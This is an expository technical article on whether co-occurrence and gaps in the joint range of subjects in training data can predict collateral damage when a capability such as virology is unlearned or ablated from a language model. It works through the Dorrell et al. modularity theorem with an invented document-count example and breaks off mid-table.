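# Predicting how entangled a capability will be from its co-occurrence with other capabilities in training data

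## What it means for two capabilities to be entangled

Developers of AI language models sometimes want a model that lacks a particular body of knowledge. Detailed virology is the usual example, because what a vaccine maker needs to know overlaps with what a weapon maker needs to know, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Removing virology from a model tends to remove other capabilities too. A developer can remove it and test how much general biology remains, but it would be more useful to know beforehand. One proposal is to predict this from the training data alone, using how often the text requires virology and the rest of biology together, and which combinations of the two never occur.

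### Capabilities and their removal

A capability is something a model can do or knows about. Roland and colleagues define it informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task, and they measure it by the model's loss on a fixed set of texts. Loss is higher when the model predicts the next word less well. Another option is accuracy on a set of questions. In an experiment, "virology" therefore means a specific set of texts or questions. Roland and colleagues used a collection of papers from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical and life-sciences literature. A team with a different collection could reach a different answer about what virology is entangled with.

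The model has layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation, and passes that on. Ablation means deleting units or the weights that connect them, or setting the units' activations to zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing with replacing a unit's activation with its average or with its value on a contrasting input. Both zeros and averages can put the network into a state that never occurred in training, so some of the measured harm may come from that disturbance rather than from losing the unit's contribution.

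Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability, usually by training it further. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers apply the term, reserves "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training examples, and uses "derived capability" for competence that generalises beyond those examples. Removing virology means removing a derived capability, because the developer cares whether the model can help someone work with a dangerous virus, whichever documents it learned that from.

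Researchers describe the removal of any capability with two sets of data. The forget set represents the capability to be removed, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. In *Gradient Routing*, for example, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on children's stories. The forget set contained every story with words such as "tree" or "forest", a fifth of the data, and the retain set contained the rest.

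Collateral damage is the performance the model loses on the retain set because of the removal. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made an 8-billion-parameter model unlearn small sets of Wikipedia passages by gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse so that the model gets worse at the chosen text. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the forgotten passages, by 3.6 points on questions about other passages from the same subject area, and by 2.9 points on questions about unrelated subjects.

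A raw drop of this kind is hard to compare across experiments, because a method that removes little of the target will also do little damage elsewhere. Su and colleagues therefore divide the added loss on another set of text by the added loss on the forget set. A ratio of zero means the removal was perfectly selective, a ratio of one means loss rose equally on both sets, and a ratio above one means it rose more on the other text.

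Developers can also act before or during training. Data filtering removes unwanted material so that the model never learns from it, but it is hard to decide what to remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites an earlier filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its target, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous biology, and it discarded more than 8% of the training data. In its own experiments on removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the paper compares a filter that dropped only biology articles with a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science, because those articles probably teach some biology too.

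Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which keeps the unwanted material in the training data but lets it update only a designated part of the network. The developer then ablates that part. Roland and colleagues used this principle to build a removable virology module, which a developer could leave on for trusted users. They concede that cleanly separating a target capability from a desired one may be impossible by any method when the two overlap heavily.

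### Three things that go by one name

The literature uses "entangled" in at least three senses, and much of the confusion about whether training data can predict entanglement comes from conflating them.

In one sense, entanglement is a property of text. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) calls facts entangled when the same passage teaches both a fact to be forgotten and a fact to be kept, as when one paragraph about an invented person gives his birth year, his job and the names of his children. Entanglement between two capabilities in this sense is their co-occurrence, or how often the same document, passage or sentence involves both capabilities. Anyone with the training data can count this before a model exists.

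Another sense of entanglement, more clearly called representational overlap, is a property of a trained model. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activations that prompts for different concepts produced in image generators. Their "entanglement coefficient" is the fraction of one concept's region of activation space that other concepts also occupy. They estimate it by counting how many of the concept's activations lie within a set distance of some activation from a related concept. The estimate was 0.81 for "horse", whose related concepts include donkeys and foals, and 0.27 for "castle", which had almost the same number of related concepts.

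Entanglement is best defined as the damage that removing one capability does to another, because that damage is what a developer ultimately cares about. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) use the word in nearly this sense in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They trained small networks on a puzzle in which some bits of the input select a group of other bits, and the network must report whether an odd number of the selected bits are on. The puzzle had two families of subtasks, and no training example used both. They then deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore performance on one family with a little retraining. Often the networks could recover part of the other family too, so the neurons needed for the wanted skill had preserved some of the unwanted one.

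*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) uses "entanglement" in another sense, for the strength of a fact's connections to other facts in a model. Before unlearning, highly connected facts were easier to recall. This relation weakened after one unlearning method and reversed after another, so that the most connected facts became the least likely to survive. Whether a high entanglement score means a fact is more or less likely to survive can therefore depend on the removal method.

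Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) show in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* that co-occurrence, representational overlap and damage from unlearning can vary separately. They trained six language models on the same Wikipedia text, so co-occurrence was identical in all six, but altered the training procedure to vary how much biology overlapped with everything else. The damage also depended on more than the overlap. At the same level of forgetting, one unlearning method added about a hundred times less loss on the retain set than another. Co-occurrence counts from the training text could not have predicted the differences between the models or between the unlearning methods.

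### The proposal as two links

The proposal connects the three properties in a chain. It has a link from data to units and a link from units to damage.

- **From data to units.** When two capabilities vary together across the training data, or when the data contain only some of the possible combinations of the two, training should tend to produce units that serve both.
- **From units to damage.** Deleting or altering units that serve both capabilities should harm the one that the developer meant to keep.

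The reasoning that links data to units comes from theoretical neuroscience. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) asked why some brain cells respond to a single variable, such as an animal's position, while others respond to a mixture. They treat the data as a set of source variables, which are underlying quantities that vary between examples and that the network must represent. A unit is modular if it depends on one source variable and mixed if it depends on several. They proved that in small idealised networks that keep their activity low, whether units become modular or mixed depends largely on the variables' joint range, which is the set of combinations that occur, however rarely.

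In text, the source variables might be how much detailed virology a passage requires and how much general molecular biology it requires. Many passages require molecular biology but no virology, while passages that require advanced virology but no molecular biology may hardly exist. If there are none, the joint range of the two variables is missing a corner, and an efficient network may do better with mixed units than with separate ones. On this view, a low co-occurrence count doesn't guarantee separate units, because two capabilities that never appear together also can leave a corner empty. The shared neurons that Michaud and colleagues found are at least compatible with this, since each of their training examples used exactly one of two families of subtasks.

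For the link from data to units to hold in a language model, a broad capability such as virology would have to behave like a source variable, although it is a bundle of many facts and skills. The model would also have to be under pressures like those in the theory. Dorrell and colleagues note that modern networks have rough counterparts to these pressures in activation functions that rule out negative values and in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. But ordinary language-model training does not usually penalize activity itself, and in one of their tests, units became modular only when they imposed the constraints.

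For co-occurrence to predict entanglement, the data would also have to matter more than everything else that shapes a network. The evidence for this is mixed. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words found in stretches of Wikipedia text. Words that occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", ended up with aligned internal directions, so each helped to reconstruct the other. This is encouraging, although aligned directions are not quite the same as shared units. But with the same data, the clustering of related words weakened when the researchers gave the network more capacity and returned when they added weight decay.

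Chance also affects entanglement. In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, its degree depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of training. Only some networks separated the two families of subtasks well enough that pruning to keep one removed the other. Units can also come to respond to unrelated things for reasons that have little to do with co-occurrence, for instance because a network has more features to represent than dimensions. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

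When two capabilities share units, removing one damages the other only if three conditions hold. The retained capability must depend on the shared units, since a unit can respond to a topic without contributing much to performance on it. The removal method must disturb those units. The network must also have no easy substitute for them, or a little retraining on the retain set will repair the damage. Wybitul and colleagues, in language models, and Wang and colleagues, in image generators, both report that more overlap brings more damage.

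A correlation between co-occurrence and damage would not by itself show that co-occurrence in training leads capabilities to share units, because the text used for unlearning can also cause damage directly. If a developer unlearns a fact by gradient ascent on the paragraph that taught it, and that paragraph also states facts the developer wants to keep, the procedure trains the model against those facts too, whether or not they share any units with the target. A test of the proposal has to separate this damage from damage that occurs because training led the facts to share units.

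### What a forecast from data would add

The main advantage of forecasting from the corpus is that it can be done before training, when filtering and gradient routing both require the developer to decide which documents count as virology and what to do with them. Mistakes take a lot of compute to fix. In one comparison by Roland and colleagues, filtering took five times the training compute of a single run because each of five combinations of capabilities needed its own model. With a forecast, the developer could learn which neighbouring subjects are at risk while there is still time to change which documents count as virology or add text that fills a gap.

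Su and colleagues have shown that damage from unlearning can be predicted once a language model has been trained. Their predictor estimates the damage ratio before the unlearning run begins, using features of the forget set and of the text at risk, such as length, vocabulary and semantic distance. For subject areas left out of its training, the best version explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in damage, depending on the model and the unlearning method. Training the predictor required the results of a hundred earlier unlearning runs for each pairing of model and method. Its success shows that damage varies with the content of the texts to a fair degree, which any forecast from data requires, but it does not test the proposed mechanism because the predictor's features do not include co-occurrence in the training data.

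### Who has proposed this before

Parts of the chain have already been published, and the closest statement concerns image generators. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) observes that erasing one concept often erases harmless concepts that appear alongside it, so a model made to forget nudity may also fail to draw a person. It suggests, citing earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, that this might happen because models encode co-occurring concepts in overlapping regions. This possible explanation links co-occurrence to overlap and overlap to unintended erasure, but the paper does not explain why training would produce the overlap.

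*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) addresses the link from units to damage. It argues that networks trained well past the point of fitting their training data develop modular circuits, which make unlearning cleaner because training updates for different examples interfere less. The supporting analysis assumes that each example activates each module independently of the others. Capabilities that regularly occur together would break that assumption, so the argument does not establish that unlearning would be cleaner for them.

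This question appears in *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda that followed the first work on gradient routing, with virology as the leading example. The agenda treats entanglement as a property of a set of capabilities together with a learning algorithm, so it may depend on the training procedure as well as the data. One of its illustrations comes from Cloud and colleagues, who trained a network to compress and reconstruct images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and found that its internal code also worked for the digits 5 to 9, which it had never seen. Its research questions include when capabilities can be separated and how much the answer varies between training runs, but it does not mention joint range.

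Dorrell and colleagues apply their theory to brain recordings and small networks and do not discuss removing capabilities. Nobody appears to have published work using the theory to predict collateral damage in language models, which would mean extrapolating from a result about much simpler systems.

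## How gaps in the joint range of two variables produce shared units

A unit whose activity cannot fall below zero needs an added constant to keep it from going negative, and that constant adds to the penalty the network is trained to minimize on every example. When two source variables never reach certain extremes together, sharing one unit and one constant can incur a smaller penalty than using two separate units. Dorrell and colleagues worked out exactly when sharing occurs in a very simple network, then looked for the same pattern in more complicated ones.

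### The model

The network, which Dorrell and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, is a linear autoencoder. It turns its input into unit activities and then reconstructs the input from them, using only weighted sums and added constants at both steps. The input is a list of source variables, s, with one number for each variable, and the list of unit activities is z. Three conditions must hold on every example in the data:

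- z = Ws + b, so each activity is a weighted sum of the source variables plus a constant.
- s = Vz + c, so weighted sums of the activities, plus constants, recover the source variables exactly.
- z ≥ 0, so no activity is negative.

W and V are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants, known as biases. The network has more units than there are source variables. Many settings of the weights and biases meet the three conditions, and the theory concerns the cheapest, which minimises

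⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W‖² + ‖V‖²).

Here ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared activities, and the angle brackets mean an average over the examples. ‖W‖² and ‖V‖² are the sums of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the weights count relative to the activity. These penalties represent the energy a brain spends on firing and on connections between neurons.

### Why a missing corner makes a mixed unit cheap

Consider a unit that carries two source variables:

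z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b₁₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the unit's weights and b₁₂ is its bias. To keep the algebra short, suppose that both variables average zero across the data, extend equally far above and below zero, and are uncorrelated. The weighted sum is then negative on some examples, so the bias has to raise it to zero or above. The smallest bias that does so is b₁₂ = −min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂), where the minimum is over the examples that actually occur.

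The alternative is two modular units, w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. Each needs only enough bias for its own variable, so b₁ = −min(w₁s₁) and b₂ = −min(w₂s₂).

To compare the costs, note that a unit's average squared activity is its variance plus the square of its average activity. Since the variables average zero, the average activity is just the bias. The variance of the mixed unit equals the combined variance of the two modular units, because the variables are uncorrelated, so the variances cancel. Only the biases remain, and the mixed unit is cheaper when

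b₁₂² < b₁² + b₂².

Suppose both weights are positive. If some example has both variables at their lowest values, the joint bias must offset both, so b₁₂ = b₁ + b₂. Its square is b₁² + b₂² + 2b₁b₂, which is always more than b₁² + b₂², the sum of the modular units' squared biases. If no such example exists, the joint bias can be smaller.

For instance, suppose both variables run from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1. The two modular units each need a bias of 1, so their squared biases add up to 2. If both variables can equal −1 at once, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4. If the sum of the variables never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so mixing is better. With a smaller gap that lets the sum reach −1.6, the square is 2.56 and separate units are still better. Mixing becomes better once the lowest sum rises above −√2, or about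 −1.41.

The same argument applies to the other corners if the weights have different signs. A unit with a positive weight on general molecular biology and a negative weight on virology needs a large bias only if some text combines a lot of virology with very little molecular biology. If no such text exists, the unit can track something like "molecular biology without virology" without a large bias, and it will be mixed.

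The penalty on the weights does not change this. Dorrell and colleagues show that, for a given strength of encoding, the weight penalty is smallest when the network encodes different source variables along perpendicular directions, which modular units always do. So only the activity penalty can favour mixing. When it does, adding a very weak mixed unit to a modular network immediately reduces the activity penalty and hardly changes the weight penalty. The best solution is then at least partly mixed, whatever the value of λ.

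### The exact condition

Theorem 2.1 in the paper drops the simplifying assumptions. It covers any number of source variables and allows them to be correlated. For two variables, measured from their averages, the cheapest network is modular if and only if every pair of non-zero weights satisfies

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂C > (w₁m₁)² + (w₂m₂)².

C is the covariance, the average of s₁ times s₂, which is positive when the variables tend to rise and fall together. m₁ and m₂ are the lowest values of the two variables. The theorem requires flipping a variable's sign where necessary so that its lowest value is no further from the average than its highest. With more than two variables, the left side has a covariance term for every pair. If any choice of weights violates the inequality, the optimal network has some mixed units.

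The condition depends on the extremes of the joint range, which determine the joint bias, and on the pairwise correlations. The correlations matter because the variances no longer cancel when the variables are correlated. How densely the examples fill the middle of the joint range affects the condition only by changing the averages and correlations.

If the data occupy every extreme corner of the two variables' joint range, the optimal network is modular however strongly the variables are correlated. A mixed unit's activity is then the sum of two nonnegative parts, one for each variable. Its square is the sum of the parts' squares plus twice their product. Correlation can change the size of that product but cannot make it negative, so mixing never reduces the squared activity. Correlation can make mixing optimal only when a corner is missing.

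Dorrell and colleagues also describe the condition geometrically. Each example is a point on a plot, and a rubber band stretched around all the points marks their outer boundary. The lowest values and the covariance together define an ellipse centred on the average, and the network is modular if and only if the band encloses the whole ellipse. In the numerical example above, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 inside a square with sides of length 2. The network would stay modular if a corner of the square were cut off, as long as the cut did not enter the circle. If the magnitude of the covariance exceeds the product of the two lowest values, the curve is no longer a closed ellipse, no set of points can enclose it, and the network must mix.

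### Range in place of independence

An earlier paper, *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022), made the much stronger assumption that the source variables are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. It proved that similar networks become modular under this assumption. Independent variables take every combination of their extremes, so all the corners are occupied and the newer theorem also predicts modularity.

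The two results differ when variables are dependent, as they usually are in text. A passage that requires virology is far more likely than an average passage to require molecular biology, and the same is true of almost any two neighbouring subjects. A theorem about independent variables does not apply to such pairs. Under the range condition, some dependent pairs should still get separate units, depending mostly on whether the rare, extreme combinations exist.

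### Tests that separate range from correlation

Dorrell and colleagues first checked the theorem in the linear autoencoder. When they removed a single critical example from one dataset, the points no longer enclosed the ellipse, and the optimal units went from modular to mixed. They then generated many datasets and measured how far the weights of the most mixed unit tilted away from the nearest single variable. The condition correctly identified which datasets gave modular units, and larger violations tended to produce more mixing. A general measure of statistical dependence did not predict the outcome. The theorem covers exactly this case, so these results are more a check on the mathematics than evidence about other networks.

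The more informative tests used networks that the theorem does not cover. To make the source variables dependent, the researchers either removed examples from a corner of the joint range, or left the range largely intact and introduced a correlation or removed examples from the middle. They compared the results at similar levels of dependence. They scored modularity by how much of the information in each unit was about a single source variable, after accounting for the information the variables share.

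One task used a 9-by-9 image divided into nine regions, with a single lit pixel. The network had to report which region contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"), each as a number from one to nine. It had 25 hidden units whose activity could not be negative, and training penalised activity and weights. When all 81 combinations occurred equally often, some units encoded "what" and others encoded "where". Without these constraints, units encoded both.

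Removing more combinations from one corner made the units more mixed. Duplicating examples along a diagonal, which correlates "what" and "where" but keeps every combination, caused less mixing for the same amount of dependence. Deleting combinations along the diagonals, from the middle outwards, did not make the units mix, even when the deletions reached one example in each corner. Removing a single example from one corner did not make them mix either, which fits the linear theory because on a grid of this size the neighbouring combinations are almost as extreme as the missing one.

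Removing corners from the joint range also mixed the units more than correlations or gaps in the middle did in a nonlinear autoencoder, which had to reconstruct three source variables, each with 21 possible values, from a layer of six units. The same ordering appeared with 12,288 images that varied in six factors, taken from Isaac3D, a dataset of realistic scenes with known underlying factors. In that experiment, each of the network's 12 internal units was restricted to ten possible values, and training penalised large weights heavily. The ordering held even though activity was not penalised directly, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one particular form of energy penalty.

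Dorrell and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back in at each time step, to produce two waves of different frequencies. When one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other, large corners of the waves' joint range stayed empty, and units encoded both waves. When the ratio was irrational, the waves eventually came arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and each unit encoded only one wave. Ratios such as 3 to 2 left gaps, but those at the corners were too small to cause mixing, and each unit again encoded only one wave, although the researchers proved this only in limited cases. Nonlinear networks behaved in the same way.

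They also trained 64-unit networks to imitate small "teacher" networks whose joint range they could control. Modularity survived correlations that left the corners in place, but was destroyed when the corners were removed. Thinning out the examples in the corners also reduced modularity, though more slowly. Under the theorem, a corner counts as occupied however few examples it holds, so this result hints that frequency matters too, although the thinning also narrowed the range somewhat.

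A further experiment addressed conflicting findings about grid cells, neurons that fire at a regular lattice of locations as an animal moves around. In one study of rats, the cells' firing patterns warped towards rewards, but in another they continued to encode location alone. Reward and location were correlated in both studies, but in the second the animals sometimes foraged for randomly placed rewards, so any location could be rewarded. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to report their own position in a small room and their displacement from a reward. They varied the share of rooms in which the reward sat in one of two fixed places. The units stayed modular until the reward sat in one of those places in every room.

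One of their demonstrations shows that a unit can appear mixed when it actually encodes a single unmeasured variable. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each unit encoded a single object. When they analysed the units using the positions of only two objects, units for the third appeared mixed because its position was correlated with the other two. In a language model, a unit that seems to serve both virology and immunology might likewise encode a third, unmeasured subject.

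### Limits of the theory

Dorrell and colleagues note that their proofs require perfect reconstruction, which is why a combination with a tiny probability can have the same effect as a common one. A real network can get rare examples wrong with little effect on its total error. They illustrate this with a dataset of four points at the corners of a square. One point had a probability of 1%, and the other three shared the rest equally. With a heavy penalty on errors, the network reconstructed all four points and its units were modular. With a lighter penalty, it reconstructed the rare point less accurately and mixed the two variables. For a language model, a corner that contains only a handful of documents may have the same effect as an empty one, and the theorem doesn't give the number of documents at which it would begin to make a difference.

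The proofs also assume that activities depend linearly on the source variables, which matters more than the successful nonlinear tests suggest. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected one of their original theorems, which omitted this assumption and is false without it. Their counterexample has two independent variables and four units. The units encode the positive and negative parts of the variables' sum and difference, with one unit for each part. All four units are mixed even though every corner is occupied, and the code uses half the energy of the best linear code with the same total readout weight. By the same calculation, a modular code that splits the variables themselves into positive and negative parts would use the same energy, so energy gives no reason to prefer either code.

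This loophole may be less important for specialised subjects. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, analysed when a network should split a single variable across two units in this way. For a variable that is never negative, splitting stops being worthwhile once the probability of a zero exceeds the square of the variable's average divided by the average of its square. Most text requires no virology at all, so the amount of virology in a passage probably passes this threshold easily. This extrapolates from one variable to several, but it makes the linear theory a somewhat better guide to rare subjects than the counterexample alone suggests.

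When Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on inputs that were nonlinear functions of the source variables, the early layers were mixed and only the later ones became modular. Two capabilities might therefore share units in some layers but not in others.

The original theory also supplies the source variables to the network separately. A language model receives words, and no input specifies how much virology a passage requires. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues extended the theorem to inputs that are weighted mixtures of the source variables. If two variables affect the input in similar ways, the penalty on the weights pushes the network to encode them in similar ways too. Depending on its direction, this effect can produce mixed units where the joint range alone would produce modular ones, or the reverse. The extended condition depends on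 λ and on how the input mixes the variables, as well as on the data's extremes and correlations. A forecast based only on the joint range would miss this effect, and the omission could be significant for virology and molecular biology because they share so much vocabulary.

Finally, the theorem gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas a developer would want to know how much two capabilities will overlap. In the linear experiments, larger violations of the condition came with more mixing, but Dorrell and colleagues present this as a rough heuristic. The full condition also applies only to source variables that are single numbers. For variables with several dimensions, they proved that a complete joint range leads to modular units, but they have not proved how large a gap must be to cause mixing. Virology has many dimensions, so the part of the theory that would predict its entanglement remains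 unproved.

### From small networks to transformers

Transformer language models depart from the theory in several ways. Their layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and these numbers can be negative. Attention, which moves information between positions in the text, has no counterpart in the autoencoder. A language model also appears to represent more features than it has neurons, whereas the theorem assumes more units than source variables.

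Neurons may not be the right units to examine. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, observed that interpretable features in language models are typically combinations of very many neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the models' feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for finding interpretable features. This result makes a theory about individual neurons more relevant than it seemed in 2024.

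Capabilities can also be separable when no single neuron serves only one of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two unrelated tasks, they scored how well ablation could harm either one while sparing the other. In networks whose activities could not be negative, ablating individual units scored 0.59. In networks that allowed negative activities, it scored zero, much as the theory predicts. But in those same networks, ablating directions that cut across many units scored 0.37, and 0.47 when the directions did not have to be perpendicular.

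Saha and colleagues found a similar result in language models, where grammar and meaning separated much better along such directions than by neuron. For these models, however, they tested whether each set of directions could retrieve similar sentences, and did not ablate anything. Mixed neurons in a language model would therefore be a problem for a developer who planned to delete neurons, but not necessarily for one who could remove directions.

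Even if researchers found mixed neurons, gaps in the data might not be the cause. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) proposes that, in networks with nonnegative activities, learning itself tends to produce mixed units because it reuses the same nodes for several purposes. To tell the two explanations apart in a language model, researchers would have to change which combinations occur in the training text and see whether the sharing changes too.

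## Computing a prediction from document counts

For two yes-or-no variables, four document counts are enough to check the condition that determines whether units are modular or mixed. The example below uses the model and energy terms of Dorrell and colleagues, but its numbers are invented and it doesn't appear in their paper.

### A corpus of 1,000 documents

Suppose 900 of 1,000 documents require neither general biology nor virology, 80 require general biology only, and 20 require both. None requires virology only. Let g be 1 if a document requires general biology and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the same for virology.

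Two neurons encode these variables, with A = g − εv and B = v. ε is between 0 and 1 and sets how much A mixes the two subjects. Both neurons are modular at ε = 0, while A represents "general biology without virology" at ε = 1. We hold the gains at 1 to keep the algebra short, so A always contains exactly one unit of g and B exactly one unit of v. The theorem assumes spare neurons, which stay at zero here.

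| Document requires | Number | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subject | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| General biology only | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 1 − ε | 1 |
| Virology only | 0 | (−ε) | (1) |

A would go negative only on a document that required virology alone. There are none, so A needs no bias.

The activity energy is the average of A² + B² over the documents. B contributes 0.02. A contributes 0.08 from the biology-only documents and 0.02(1 − ε)² from the shared ones. The total is

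0.12 − 0.04ε + 0.02ε².

When ε is small, the middle term outweighs the last, so a little mixing saves energy.

Mixing also makes the weights larger. The encoding weights are 1, −ε and 1, and their squares add up to 2 + ε². To recover the variables, the network computes v = B and g = A + εB, and the squares of these readout weights also add up to 2 + ε². The weight energy is therefore 4λ + 2λε², where λ is the price of weights relative to activity. The total energy is lowest at

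ε = 0.02 / (0.02 + 2λ).

This is above zero for every λ, so some mixing always lowers the total energy. With λ = 0.01, the best ε is 0.5 and the total energy falls from 0.16 to 0.15. The best ε is about 0.09 with λ = 0.1 and about 0.91 with λ = 0.001.

If training could also adjust the network's gains, the numbers would be different, but the network would still mix. A single violation of the inequality in Theorem 2.1 is enough for mixing, and for the weights 1 and −ε, the left side is less than the right side by 0.04ε.

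Mixing in the other direction does not lower the energy. If B were v − δg for some positive δ, it would be −δ on the 80 biology-only documents, so it would need a bias of δ to stay at zero or above. That bias would also be active on the 900 documents that need neither subject, adding 0.9δ² to the energy. Virology therefore has its own neuron because some documents need biology but not virology. Every document that needs virology also needs biology, so general biology does not have its own neuron.

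### What deletion would damage

If a developer deletes B to remove virology, the readout of v becomes 0 on every document, as intended. The readout of g changes from A + εB to A. It is still 1 on the 80 biology-only documents, but falls from 1 to 1 − ε on the 20 shared documents. If the developer deletes A instead, virology is intact because the network reads v from B alone. The readout of g falls to 0 on the 80 biology-only documents and to ε on the 20 shared ones.

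The predicted damage affects only text that needs both subjects. It is also one-sided, since removing virology harms general biology but removing general biology does not harm virology.

Deleting B, the modular neuron, causes the collateral damage. B responds only to virology, but the readout of general biology uses it to correct for the virology that A subtracts. A researcher who looked for neurons that respond to both subjects would flag A and overlook B. The effect of deleting a neuron depends on which capabilities use its output, and these can differ from the subjects it responds to.

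Whether anyone would notice the damage depends on the retain set. A developer would probably put the 20 shared documents in the forget set, because they contain virology, and test the model on the 80 biology-only documents. The measured collateral damage would be zero. The loss would show up only in general biology questions asked in a virological setting, such as how a host cell's ribosomes translate viral RNA, and a retain set of ordinary biology questions might not include any of these.

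In this example, the counts predict which capability suffers and on which documents, but not how large the damage is. That depends on λ, and nobody knows what value of λ would best represent the pressures on a language model, so the size of the damage has to come from experiments.

### One virology-only document

Turn one of the biology-only documents into a virology-only document. The counts become 900, 79, 20 and 1. A would now equal −ε on the new document, so it needs a bias of ε. With the bias, A is ε on the 900 documents, 1 + ε on the 79, 1 on the 20 and 0 on the new one. Its energy is

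0.099 + 0.158ε + 0.979ε².

Any positive ε makes this larger, so the best choice is ε = 0, and deleting B no longer harms general biology. The correlation between g and v falls only from 0.43 to 0.42, so a forecast based on correlation would be nearly the same for the two corpora.

The reversal comes from the terms in ε. When no document requires virology alone, a little mixing lowers the objective by 2ε times the share of documents that require both subjects. When at least one document requires virology alone, a little mixing raises the objective by 2ε times the share that require biology alone.

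The switch is this abrupt only because the theorem requires perfect reconstruction. With a lighter penalty on errors, Dorrell and colleagues' network mixed its variables even though a corner had a probability of 1%. The new document here is ten times rarer than that.

The example can be extended to show roughly how rare is too rare. Suppose that the neurons cut off at zero, as they do in many modern networks, and that the network pays a penalty of μ times its average squared error. It can then leave out the bias and accept a mistake on the odd document, where it will report an amount ε of general biology that isn't there. This adds 0.001με² to the cost. With everything else held fixed, the best ε becomes

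0.02 / (0.02 + 2λ + 0.001μ).

With λ = 0.01, this is 0.49 when μ is 1, 0.14 when μ is 100 and 0.02 when μ is 1,000. One document in a thousand barely affects the result unless the penalty for an error is very large. The effect depends on the share of virology-only documents multiplied by that penalty, so ten such documents in a thousand would have about the same effect with a tenth of the penalty.

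The geometric (ellipse) version of the condition gives the wrong answer for the second corpus. According to Dorrell and colleagues, if the covariance is larger than the product of the two lowest values, the curve never closes and the network must mix. The covariance here is about 0.018 and the product is about 0.002, so by this rule the network must mix. But all four combinations occur, and both the direct energy count and the paper's corollary for complete ranges give modular units. The remark about open curves seems to be mistaken, because for the weights that leave the curve open, the condition only requires a square to be greater than a negative number, which is always true.

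If each of two subjects appears in less than half the documents, the curve fails to close whenever they appear together more than twice as often as they would by chance. Most neighbouring subjects probably appear together that often, so for document counts, using Theorem 2.1 or adding up the energy directly is safer.

If the "both" cell is empty and most documents need neither subject, a neuron that responds to g + v uses exactly as much activity energy as two separate neurons. The weight penalty then favours separate neurons, so with yes-or-no variables the two subjects should get separate neurons. The cells to check are therefore "virology only" and "biology only". Graded variables could behave differently.

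### Removing a direction instead of a unit

The main objection to this forecast is that the developer doesn't have to delete whole neurons. They could replace A with A + εB, which equals g, and then set B to zero. This would preserve general biology exactly on every document. It would remove virology, because the only information left would be whether the document requires general biology. Shared units therefore predict the damage from deleting units, but not from every possible edit.

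Capabilities can also share neurons because of how the neurons line up with feature directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that rotating perpendicular feature directions can make each neuron respond to several features while the directions remain perpendicular. In such a network, deleting one neuron could harm several capabilities, but removing one direction need not harm capabilities that use other directions. This is consistent with Saha and colleagues' finding that tasks separate better along directions than by neuron.

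The objection is strong, but the ideal edit requires the developer to know exactly how both capabilities are encoded. In the example this means knowing ε. In a language model it would mean finding the directions for virology and for general biology in every layer that uses them. Later layers might also use A and B in ways that a single weighted sum doesn't capture.

Established methods for removing directions also have a different aim. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) discusses methods that stop any linear classifier from detecting a concept in a network's activations, such as gender in a system that predicts people's professions. Zero covariance between the edited activations and the concept is both necessary and sufficient for this, so the edit must remove everything that varies with the concept, including useful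 information correlated with it.

One such method, LEACE, makes the smallest change that achieves this. Holstege and colleagues propose another, SPLICE, which also keeps the activations' covariance with a chosen task exactly as it was. Applying both to the first corpus, with general biology as the task and the original readout left in place, gives these values for the readout of g:

| Edit | 80 biology-only documents | 20 shared documents | 900 other documents |
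|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delete B, with ε = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
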